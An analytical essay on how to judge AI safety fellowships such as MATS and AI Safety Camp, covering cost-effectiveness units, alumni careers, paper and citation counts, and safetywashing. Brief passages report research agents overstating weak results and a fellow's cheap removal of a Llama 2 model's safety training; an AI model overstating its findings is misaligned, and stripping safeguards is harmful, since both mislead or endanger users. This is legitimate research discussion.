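To compare converted and accelerated researchers, an evaluator needs a common unit. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built one for its cost-effectiveness models of student programmes. A quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at the peak of their productivity. The scientist works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. The models add up each participant's expected research over 60 years:

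QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

The job weight s is 1 for a research scientist, 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student and 10 for a professor. Ability is a, hours of research are h, r is the topic's relevance compared with adversarial robustness, p is productivity relative to the person's peak, and k is the chance that they still work in AI. The discount d makes research a year from now worth 20% less than research today. To find the programme's benefit, the modellers subtract the total without the programme from the total with it. They then divide the benefit by the cost in millions of dollars.

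Their simplest example is a programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work from year 2 to year 60. The programme gets them to work on adversarial robustness instead of topics with no relevance to safety. If we ignore the discount and the chance that someone leaves the field, each student yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Ten students yield 11.6, or 58 per million dollars. In the full models, research stipends for undergraduates produced 340 QARYs per million dollars, a student group at a top university 140, a summer course 19, and the Atlas Fellowship for high-school students 4.7.

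The result depends most on r, the relevance of the research. The modellers calculated that a programme's estimated impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about relevance. The discount rate also changes the totals a great deal, but mostly not the ranking of the student programmes. The modellers described their inputs as first guesses, many of which practitioners made after a moment's thought.

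In the comments, Holton estimated that AI Safety Camp produces 333 QARYs per million dollars, assuming that each new researcher costs $30,000 and contributes ten QARYs. Joel Becker pointed out that ten years of work can't be worth ten QARYs with a 20% annual discount, since even an endless career would be worth only five (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5). He added that the Center's models value an engineer's work at a tenth of a scientist's. Holton then valued ten years at 4.5 QARYs, assumed that half the alumni became scientists, ignored the engineers, and got about 75 QARYs per million dollars. A three-year delay before people started work would halve that figure.

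The camp's corrected score is below 170, the Center's benchmark for directly funding a talented scientist for a year, but the two figures assume different research topics. The benchmark scientist works on trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and the Center rated that topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the camp's alumni also worked on trojans, the camp would score 750. An evaluator who counts careers therefore still has to decide which research is worth doing before anyone has done it.

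QARYs help with Kidd's distinction between converting people and accelerating them. With a 20% annual discount, an endless career that starts today is worth five QARYs and one that starts next year is worth four. Bringing someone forward by a year is worth a fifth of converting them, compared with a thirtieth without discounting. A donor who thinks the research is more urgent would use a higher discount rate, which raises the value of accelerating people relative to converting them.

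### MATS's career figures

MATS's best-known evidence about careers is that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and about 10% have founded something. The group that these figures cover has varied:

| Where and when | Alumni covered | Working in AI safety or security | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, call for its ninth cohort, 2025 | Finished before 2025 | 80% | 10% co-founded active start-ups |
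| Kidd, appeal for funds for 2026 | Finished before 2025 | 80% | 10% founded organisations or teams |
| MATS, call for summer 2026, closing in January 2026 | No limit stated | About 80% | Around 10% co-founded start-ups |
| MATS, call for autumn 2026, closing in June 2026 | Finished before 2025 | 80% | 10% co-founded active start-ups |
| MATS, website, September 2026 | No limit stated | 75% | Not given |

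The newer figure seems to include recent cohorts who have had less time to find work, so the drop from 80% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that careers have got worse. The newer figure could also include people whom MATS still pays through the extension. The figures for those who finished before 2025 stayed the same in every notice, so MATS may have been repeating a single count. Because careers take time to develop, the 80% comes from cohorts that finished before MATS added its biosecurity and field-building tracks, and it can't show whether those tracks work.

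The percentage also depends on what counts as working in AI safety. In a review of a 2024 extension with 36 fellows, MATS found that 61% were working on AI safety full-time within five months, 22% were doing some related work and 17% had no job by December. Counting those who were doing some related work raises the figure from 61% to 83%.

None of these figures measures how many people the fellowships converted or accelerated. In Arb's survey of AI Safety Camp, 17 of the 24 respondents (71%) worked in AI safety or had a side project in it, but only four called the camp pivotal. The 80% figure for MATS doesn't show whether the gap between those working in the field and those who found the program pivotal is smaller or larger there.

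Counting founders runs into the problem of Alice's five organisations again. MATS lists Apollo Research and Leap Labs among the companies its alumni co-founded. In its funding case, as Holton and Yagudin quote it, the camp claims two founders of Apollo and one of Leap Labs. Both programmes may have been necessary, but a donor who added their lists together would count both companies twice.

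## The view that counting outputs creates a new proxy

A donor who can't observe a reduction in risk and doesn't want to wait years to see how careers turn out will probably count papers and citations. On the third view of fellowships, this replaces one misleading number with another. Student chapters report how many people they recruited and fellowships report how many papers their recruits wrote, but either number can rise without AI becoming any safer.

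People who hold this view can accept that a careful reader is able to judge a paper, but they doubt that many donors or employers will read two hundred papers. Most will look at a total, and once fellows and programmes know this, Goodhart's law applies to papers as it did to the pledges in Shah's example.

### From the advertisement to the choice of project

Programmes advertise counts of their output. Anthropic told applicants for its May and July 2026 cohorts that over 80% of its first cohort had produced papers. MATS publicises its publications, citations and h-index. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, which answers worries much like Hurford's, mentions that alumni have gone on to publish safety research.

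Unlike Anthropic's percentage, MATS's paper count, citation count and h-index can't fall if a later cohort does worse, because papers and citations accumulate and a new paper never lowers an h-index. If MATS doubled in size and its average paper got worse, all three figures would still rise or stay the same.

This view also requires that funders and employers reward the counts. John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that funders do, because they can easily see whether a researcher is making progress on something but can hardly tell whether it helps humanity survive. Competition probably makes this worse, since a recruiter with hundreds of applicants has little time to read what each one wrote. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

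The evidence about employers is thin, though. Few respondents to Arb's survey thought their camp project had been crucial to getting a grant or a job. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they don't need published papers, and that it cares more about whether they can do research than about credentials.

Fellows seem to think they need papers anyway. At the start and end of its summer 2023 program, MATS asked fellows what stood between them and a successful career in alignment. By the end, they cited most obstacles less often, but they cited publication record more often, and it had become the main obstacle. MATS suggested that fellows may have discovered obstacles they had underestimated. A fellow who believes a paper is necessary will choose projects likely to produce one, even if that belief about what employers want is wrong.

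Suppose such a fellow can choose a safe project with an 80% chance of producing a minor paper, or an ambitious one with a 10% chance of a result worth twenty minor papers. The ambitious project has the higher expected value (0.1 × 20 = 2, against 0.8). A programme with 100 fellows should want all of them to choose it, since it could expect about ten major results. But each fellow would have a 90% chance of leaving without a result, and would then struggle to get the next position. Even a fellow who cares only about AI safety might take the safe project to stay in the field.

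A deadline at 12 weeks adds to the pressure. The MATS extension relieves some of it. Many fellows in the 2024 extension told MATS that the extension was often the only place where they produced "legible work", which outsiders can assess. But fellows get into the extension based on their first 12 weeks, so a project that looks hopeless in week 11 is still a problem.

Wentworth, who has mentored at MATS, illustrates the last step with two invented researchers who enter MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice (not Shah's donor) works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its overseers can't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. What she learned doesn't add to a count of papers. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other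 to help a human judge reach the truth. He gets some toy results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. Even if nobody cheats, this pattern repeated across the field selects for people who work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

Real fellowships give Alice somewhat better odds. Some MATS mentors play down outputs and encourage fellows to change direction often, so that they develop better judgement about what to work on. A mentor can also endorse a fellow who abandoned a bad idea for good reasons when that fellow applies for the extension. Fellows can publish failures informally, as the Anthropic fellows did with their abandoned "misaligned persona" project. Such posts earn little academic credit, but other researchers can use them. Somebody who counts only papers will miss this work.

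### Aiming at the count

The crudest failure is to produce more papers without doing more research. Fire and Guestrin (2018) looked for signs of this in a database of more than 120 million papers in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*. Researchers who started their careers in 1950 averaged 1.55 papers in their first ten years, and those who started in 2000 averaged 4.05. The average paper shrank from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014. Among papers with at least five references, the average number of authors rose from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014.

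Researchers could have produced these trends by splitting their studies into shorter papers and adding each other as authors, but the trends could also have arisen because email made collaboration easier and research problems came to need bigger teams. Fire and Guestrin's data can't separate the two explanations, so they support the claim that a paper means less than it used to more strongly than the claim that researchers set out to inflate their numbers.

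They report that about 72% of the papers published in 2009 had no citations five years later, but the database includes news items and letters. Among papers with at least five references, the figure was 26%.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, showed how weak methods could spread even if every scientist were honest. They simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Each laboratory has a power W, its chance of detecting a true effect, and an effort e between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer studies but also fewer false positives:

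Chance of starting a study at each step = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

False positive rate = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e)

Laboratories can always publish a new positive result and can never publish a new negative one. The table works out what this means for a careful laboratory and a hasty one, both with a power of 0.8:

| | Careful (effort 75) | Hasty (effort 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started per 100 steps | 62.5 | 76.5 |
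| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Papers per 100 steps | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Papers reporting something true | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Papers reporting something false | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 69% |

The hasty laboratory publishes two and a half times as many papers, including slightly more true ones, but most of its papers are false.

At the end of each step one laboratory closes, usually an old one. The simulation then draws ten laboratories at random, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with small random changes. When effort could change and power stayed fixed, effort fell and false findings became more common. This happened without any laboratory deciding to cut corners, because those that happened to put in less effort published more, and so more new laboratories inherited their methods.

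Smaldino and McElreath then tried to stop the decline with replication. They made every replication publishable and penalized a laboratory 100 times the value of a paper if its result failed to replicate. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. The penalties could make careful laboratories better off on average, but a few hasty ones always escaped detection, and these had the highest scores and the most descendants.

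They also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers published from 1960 to 2011. The average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the five decades, even though statisticians repeatedly criticised low power. That fits the model, but it could also mean that many researchers misunderstood statistics.

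Fellowships resemble the model in that fellows' methods vary and fellows learn many of them from mentors. It is less clear that the people with the most papers become the next mentors. MATS said it chose mentors for its summer 2023 programme chiefly by how likely their research was to reduce catastrophic risk. If MATS can judge that without relying on publication lists, selection will favour something other than output. Smaldino and McElreath expect good methods to survive in fields where the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues matter enough. AI safety researchers can also publish negative results more easily than the simulated laboratories can, as the MATS paper on circuits showed.

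A flawed count can also be better than none. If nobody in a cohort had finished anything after two years, donors would have good reason to ask what went wrong, and donors to a student chapter rarely get such a clear warning. A count is much less useful for choosing between a programme with 30 papers and one with 50, and organisers have most reason to raise their count when donors make that kind of comparison.

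### Citations from outside safety

Fellows could do careful work, write no more papers than their results justified, and still drift away from safety by choosing topics that more people cite. Far more researchers work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so a paper that helps with both has a much larger audience than one that helps only with safety. This may help explain the gap in citations between the MATS papers on self-preference and on circuits. Anyone who uses a language model as a grader has a reason to cite the first, while the second mainly interests people who study circuits.

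Citations from outside the field can be a good sign, since developers who never think about catastrophic risk may still adopt a safety technique. They are a bad sign when the cited paper mostly improves capabilities but describes the improvement as safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how easily this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to show progress.

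They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using the weighted combination of tests that varied most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at an average of 67.5%.

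| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
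| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A developer can raise its score on these by training a bigger model, and a fellow can raise it with any technique that makes models better at answering questions. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, so those are harder to misuse this way.

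A high correlation doesn't prove that a particular paper is safetywashing. If a fellow compares the same model with and without a technique, the model's size can't explain the difference. Ren and colleagues replied that researchers often ignore rules requiring such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since the benchmark could be measuring noise. The study covered models from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

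Ren and colleagues didn't study fellowships, but two of the causes they proposed could easily affect them. Researchers applying to safety funders have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety research. People also tend to count research as safety research when a safety team produced it, which Ren and colleagues call "safety by association". A fellowship that counts everything its fellows publish does this automatically.

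Two papers from the Anthropic Fellows Program set off an argument about this. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* found that some models do worse on certain problems when they reason for longer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a way to train models without labelled answers, and used TruthfulQA as one of its tests. A critic argued that neither was mainly about safety and that the second was likely to speed up capabilities. A defender answered that research often changes direction, and that a programme can accept one project in six not being about safety. The defender also asked whether fellows who had spent months on such a project should have left with nothing published. That is a humane reason to publish, but it is also the pressure that critics of paper counts complain about.

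### Crowding into popular methods

A sound paper that is clearly about safety can still add little if forty others have already used the same method on nearly the same question. Shah's warning that the next dollar does less good than the average one applies to papers too, but counting papers weights the forty-first the same as the first.

Wentworth thinks most of the field has this problem. He calls it streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He blames both selection by funders and a habit of mind. In his example, a newcomer called Carol notices the core difficulty of a problem, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier within seconds. She then finds a justification, perhaps that the easier version will make some useful progress or that future AI systems will handle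 the rest. Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, because he believes they can more often see how to begin.

Readers of MATS's report on its summer 2023 programme raised a similar worry. About a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models do, and about a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. One reader suspected that MATS was favouring projects with quick, visible results, and thought half those shares might be closer to right. MATS replied that projects which often "touch reality" usually have the highest expected value, and that it supported more speculative work as a hedge. It acknowledged that funders' preferences partly shaped its choice of mentors, though it largely agreed with those preferences. It had turned down only about two of the people who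 offered to mentor, so it couldn't have broadened its range of research much at that time by choosing differently among them.

Nobody can tell from those shares alone whether MATS was crowding. A method may be popular because it works, and a third of a cohort may be too few people to work on evaluations. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensibly prioritising problems that people can solve, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. The reviewer also cited Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. If a fellowship's value comes from those few people, crowding among the rest uses up money and mentors' time but may not do much other damage. Crowding would be more serious if it also drew in those few.

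The critics also disagree about what work the crowd is displacing. Wentworth wants more people to work directly on the core theoretical problems of alignment. Ren and colleagues concluded that top-down theorising about alignment had misled the field, and that researchers should use measurement to choose problems instead. A programme that tried to escape its proxies by following one of these critics would move towards what the other considers a mistake.

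### Paper counts when AI agents do the engineering

Until recently, a finished machine-learning paper showed at least that its authors could write the code, run the experiments and fix what broke. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can now do all of this without help. The study gave an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and web access. The original researchers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

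The human graders clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, close to those the human authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, many of which the human graders later noticed too, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A second experiment on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

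Two papers are a small sample. The graders also had their own ideas about how to answer the question, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the exercise with stronger models, which may not show the same gap in judgement. But if agents can do the engineering and still lack judgement, somebody with poor judgement can produce many more complete-looking papers than before.

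Conference reviewers won't reliably catch weak papers. Kirgis and colleagues point to two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Reviewers at a 2025 workshop also scored one of three manuscripts written by an automated system called AI Scientist-v2 above the acceptance threshold.

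Suppose reviewers accept one weak paper in ten, and each decision is independent. Someone who submits ten then has about a 65% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Kirgis and colleagues' agents used less than half of their $3,000, so ten attempts would cost under $15,000 in model fees, plus the cost of experiments. One month's maximum compute budget in a technical MATS stream would cover the model fees. A fellow could end up in this position without being dishonest, by trying many ideas quickly and writing up whatever came out. Readers of the fellow's CV would see any acceptances but not the rejections.

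Agents will also help good fellows, who can test more ideas in 12 weeks and abandon the bad ones sooner. Both kinds of fellow will have longer publication lists, so it will be harder to tell them apart by the length of their lists. The agents' worst mistakes were in how they worked. They settled for easy tests, ignored the point of a criticism and failed to start again when they should have. A mentor who meets a fellow every week can notice such mistakes, which a donor can't see from a list of papers.

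## What the publication and citation record shows

Publication and citation records can help show whether fellows finish research that anyone else uses, but they reveal little about how each fellow worked. Most of the publicly available data comes from MATS.

### The totals

Around the start of 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows, over 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. It has since published newer figures in its calls for MATS applicants in May and MATS applicants in August, and on its MATS website in September. The last two columns divide its minimum figures by the number of fellows:

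| 2026 | Fellows | Papers | Citations | h-index | Papers per fellow | Citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around January | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 | 0.34 | 17 |
| May | 527 | 200+ | 12,300+ | Not given | 0.38 | 23 |
| August | 631 | 215+ | 17,000+ | Not given | 0.34 | 27 |
| September | 631 | 220+ | 19,000+ | 59 | 0.35 | 30 |

There is only one paper for every three fellows partly because fellows often write papers together. The 47 papers for which MATS gives both the fellows and the citations average about two fellows each. The newest fellows have also had little time to finish anything. Dividing September's count of 220 papers by the 446 fellows who had taken part by January gives 0.49 papers per fellow, a slight overestimate because later fellows wrote some of those papers.

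Between January and September, the number of papers grew to about 1.5 times its earlier level, while the number of citations grew to 2.6 times. Few papers collect many citations in their first nine months, so most of the 11,600 new citations probably went to older papers. The increase is therefore weak evidence about the cohorts a donor would fund now.

The citation counts seem to come from Google Scholar. Eric Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, linked the January total to a profile there. Google Scholar includes citations from preprints and theses as well as peer-reviewed papers, and the owner of a profile chooses which papers it lists.

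### What counts as a MATS paper

MATS lists projects that "emerged from the MATS program" and names the fellows on each separately from the full list of authors. It doesn't seem to claim everything its alumni write. For example, MATS names only Hoagy Cunningham as a fellow on its most cited paper, although Aidan Ewart co-authored it and is a named fellow on two papers from the winter 2024 cohort.

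A paper needs only one fellow among its authors to count towards MATS's publication record. MATS's *Summer 2023* includes the WMDP benchmark, a test of weapons-related knowledge that Ren and colleagues used in their study of safetywashing. The benchmark paper has more than 50 authors, and MATS names one of them as a fellow. All 390 of the paper's citations count towards MATS's total if the Google Scholar profile includes it.

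The list also includes items that aren't conventional papers. MATS's *Summer 2022* includes "SolidGoldMagikarp", a forum post with 18 citations about odd strings of text that made GPT models behave erratically.

### A few papers have most of the citations

MATS's pages for its Winter 2023 and Winter 2024 cohorts give citation counts for 47 papers, totaling 7,811 citations. Five papers have half of these citations, and ten have nearly three-quarters. The average is 166 citations per paper, but the median is 52. The 23 least cited papers have 434 citations combined, fewer than Panickssery's paper on self-preference, which has 449.

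Citations to MATS papers are heavily skewed, which is normal in most fields but makes totals a poor way to compare cohorts. The summer 2023 page lists 18 papers with 3,857 citations, while the winter 2024 page lists 19 papers with 1,238. Three-quarters of the difference comes from the two most cited papers of summer 2023, which also had about six months longer to collect citations.

The h-index is a useful check here because one very highly cited paper barely affects it. MATS's h-index of 59 would be the same if its most cited paper had 100 citations instead of more than 1,000. It means that 59 papers, about a quarter of MATS's output, have at least 59 citations each, so MATS has a good many well-cited papers besides the famous ones.

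How much of this success belongs to the fellows is less clear. The table divides the citations of the five most cited papers equally among their authors:

| Paper | Citations | Fellows among the authors | Fellows' equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | 1,062 | 1 of 5 | 212 |
| *Representation Engineering* | 924 | 2 of 21 | 88 |
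| *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* | 757 | 1 of 19 | 40 |
| *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* | 671 | 4 of 6 | 447 |
| *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* | 475 | 3 of 7 | 204 |

If each paper's citations are split equally among its authors, fellows get 991 of the 3,889, or about a quarter, and the fourth paper moves to first place. Equal shares are crude because first authors in machine learning usually do most of the work. Cunningham is the first author of the paper on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. The two fellows on *Representation Engineering* are tenth and eleventh of 21 authors. Another of its authors is Alex Mallen, whom Holton and Yagudin picked as the most impactful of the people AI Safety Camp had plausibly converted, so the camp could claim some credit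 for the same 924 citations.

### How many fellows publish

Citation totals leave out the fellows who never finish a paper. The best source on them is MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which matches applications to a tracker of alumni publications.

This analysis is one of 31 dated 10 May 2026. They are unsigned and sit outside MATS's main website, so their attribution to MATS is an inference. Somebody working at or for MATS probably issued them, perhaps as a working document. Whoever made them had applications, mentors' ratings and internal reviews, which an outsider would be unlikely to get, and the overview, MATS (2026), gives first-person advice on how to choose the autumn cohort. An AI coding agent seems to have done much of the work, since the notes mention 16 automated tests for errors in the data and saving a problem to "project memory".

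The tables are safer to use than the written summaries, which contain mistakes. One summary gives the sample sizes behind a set of predictions as about 50 to 80 fellows, but the table lists 21, 26, 42 and 87. The same summary puts the ninth cohort's time to publish at about six months, but it was about four if the cohort started in January 2026, as winter cohorts usually do.

The tables also have gaps. The tracker has 584 entries, but the rows of the publication table add up to 382 fellows. Some of the difference may be due to people who took part more than once, because the analysis counts each fellow only in their latest cohort.

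The original table labels cohorts 5.0, 5.1, 6.0 and so on. MATS used "MATS 5.1" for the extension that followed its winter 2024 programme, so the rows ending in ".1" are almost certainly extension fellows. The rows ending in ".0" then contain the people who stopped after the main programme. Rearranged that way, the shares with at least one publication are:

| Cohort | Main programme only | Extension | Everyone |
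|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2024) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 (winter 2025) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| Cohorts 5 to 8 | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) | 203 of 295 (69%) |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 (14%) | No row yet | 12 of 87 (14%) |

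About seven in ten fellows from cohorts 5 to 8 had published something, which is a strong result for a programme that takes newcomers. It is unclear whether the analysis counts preprints, forum posts or work unrelated to safety. It also includes only 51 of the 63 fellows in the winter 2024 cohort. The publication rate among those 51 was 65%, but the rate for the full cohort could be anywhere from 52% to 71%, depending on how many of the missing 12 had published.

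The ninth cohort's 14% is an early figure. Its fellows had finished the main programme only weeks before the count, and the extension, which produces most of the papers, had barely begun. The figure also isn't comparable with the 8.0 row, because the ninth cohort's row includes all its fellows and the 8.0 row includes only those who didn't extend. Many of the eighth cohort's extension fellows would still have been working in May 2026, which could also explain much of that cohort's lower rate.

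These explanations don't rule out a real decline. MATS has grown quickly, and a larger cohort may include fellows who are less likely to publish. MATS could test for a decline by comparing how much each cohort had published at the same age, such as 18 months after it started.

### Why extension fellows publish more

The 2024 extension gave fellows four more months. They told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum in the ten weeks of the main programme and were far from having publishable results.

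But MATS also selected the people who got the extension, and they needed outside funding and approval from their mentor and reviewers. Of the 50 who applied, 36 got in. People who meet those conditions would probably publish more than their peers even without an extension. People who leave after 12 weeks may also have taken jobs that give them no reason to publish.

The publication table can't separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of selection. It would help to know what became of the 14 rejected applicants, especially those who narrowly missed out, since they wanted to continue too.

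Some of the difference between fellows who publish and those who don't was visible before they arrived. The May analysis includes a statistical model that predicts from applications who would go on to publish. If one picks a fellow who published and another who didn't, the model ranks the first above the second 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. Guessing would get 50%. The model had an easy test, because the analysis scored it on the same fellows it had learned from, and the samples were tiny. For the 21 fellows in the 8.0 group, the 95% interval runs from 56% to 97%. Still, it suggests that part of MATS's publication record comes from choosing people who were already likely to publish. (Publishing also differs from impressing a mentor, who rates a fellow before most of the papers exist.)

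Fellows who did the extension averaged slightly more citations than those who stopped after the main programme, but the differences are too small to mean much. The averages were 46 and 42 for the winter 2024 cohort, and 38 and 33 for summer 2024. A single paper with 449 citations would add 17 to the average of a group of 26.

In a MATS survey, about 75% of the 2024 extension fellows had published in some form, close to the 76% in the table. This is only a rough check, because the survey counted blog posts and code and its follow-up reached only 18 people. MATS's retrospective, which reports the survey, also gives a figure of 57%, but defines it in one place as the share of published work that a conference accepted and in another as the share of all fellows with a peer-reviewed paper. Under the first definition, only about 43% of the fellows had a paper accepted at a conference (0.75 × 0.57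 ≈ 0.43).

### Papers at the main machine-learning conferences

A 2026 count of conference papers doesn't depend on MATS's own list. It covers all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 through ICML 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The safety papers were then searched for known safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and each paper was assigned to the organisation presumed to have led it.

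MATS came first with 48 papers, just ahead of the Canadian research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. But the counting rule favours fellowships. The compilers credited a company with a paper only if its own staff led the work, while a mention in the acknowledgments could be enough for a fellowship. If a MATS fellow wrote a paper with a DeepMind mentor and two university researchers and thanked MATS, the compilers would credit the paper to MATS. When they counted every paper with at least one author from a company, DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The 48 papers are good evidence that MATS supported a lot of research that passed peer review, but they don't show that it is the field's leading research organisation.

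Those 48 papers are also only about a fifth of the 220 that MATS reports. Some of the rest were probably too recent, or appeared as preprints or at workshops, and others went to different conferences. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, for instance, won an award at ACL, a conference on language processing, according to MATS. The search could also miss a credit deep in an appendix. Policy fellows hardly feature, since only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers were about policy and governance.

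In the same count, five of the nine safety papers accepted by the three conferences in 2019 had a tie to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026, with NeurIPS still to come, the search covered 954 safety papers and found such a tie in 150. The share of papers with a tie fell from 56% to 16%, though their number rose thirtyfold.

The first percentage is based on only nine papers, so it could easily have been very different. The list of organisations is also incomplete, and the definition of safety is broad enough to include research on adversarial robustness, which many people pursue with no particular interest in catastrophic risk. But unless the search missed most of the researchers' ties to the organisations it tracked, the main growth came from researchers outside them.

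This makes it harder to justify a fellowship by the number of papers it produces. A handful of extra safety papers would have made a large difference at the 2019 conferences, but by 2026 they would have joined about 800 from people with no known tie to the safety organisations. A donor would need a reason to think that fellows are doing work those people would not do, or doing it better.

### What citations are evidence of

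Citations are best at showing whether other researchers have taken up a piece of work. More than 1,000 papers cite the work on sparse autoencoders, so many researchers have at least heard of it, and later fellows clearly used it. One group applied the method to a different part of language models, and another compared its own alternative, called transcoders, with it. Readers can see in each later paper what it took from the earlier one.

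Some of MATS's citations also come from fellows citing other fellows, but probably not many. If each of the 220 papers cited five earlier MATS papers, that would account for 1,100 of the 19,000 citations.

Citation counts are a poor guide to how much a paper reduces risk. *The Reversal Curse*, from summer 2023, has 461 citations. It found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The abstract doesn't mention safety. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, from winter 2024, examines whether an AI system that accepts being shut down in one setting will still accept it in a slightly different one. That question is close to the central concerns of AI safety, but the paper has two citations.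 Other researchers may have judged that its mathematics wouldn't carry over to real systems, or few people may work on the question, and the citation count alone doesn't show which.

Like the work on smart contracts, a widely cited safety paper may also help attackers. Simon Lermen, a summer 2023 fellow, and two colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. The modified model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests. The researchers wanted developers to consider this danger before releasing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or retrain it. Some of the paper's 173 citations may come from people designing models that resist such tampering and others from people making it cheaper, and the count doesn't separate the two.

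Citations also can't measure what the programme contributed. The paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, has 757 citations and had 18 authors besides the MATS fellow Meg Tong. The citation count doesn't show whether they would have written much the same paper without a fellow or whether Tong's work was essential to it. It also doesn't show whether Tong would have joined the project without MATS, which is the kind of question MATS asked its former fellows in a 2024 survey.

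## Whether those who judge fellows' work agree

If a fellow's work shows how good the research is, people who judge the same fellow separately should mostly agree. MATS can test this because reviewers grade a research plan that fellows write during the programme, mentors rate the same fellows, and MATS records what alumni publish.

### Plan grades, mentors' ratings and publications

The May 2026 analysis of MATS's data, which probably came from MATS itself, compares these measures using rank correlations, as Ren and colleagues did for benchmarks, but writes them as decimals (0.5 instead of 50%). The correlations below come from MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, and the rough 95% intervals follow from the sample sizes:

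| Cohort | Plan grade and mentor's rating | 95% interval | Plan grade and having published | Plan grade and number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (winter 2025) | 0.23 (72 fellows) | 0.00 to 0.44 | 0.08 (76 fellows) | 0.03 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 0.11 (98 fellows) | −0.09 to 0.30 | −0.03 (100 fellows) | −0.04 |
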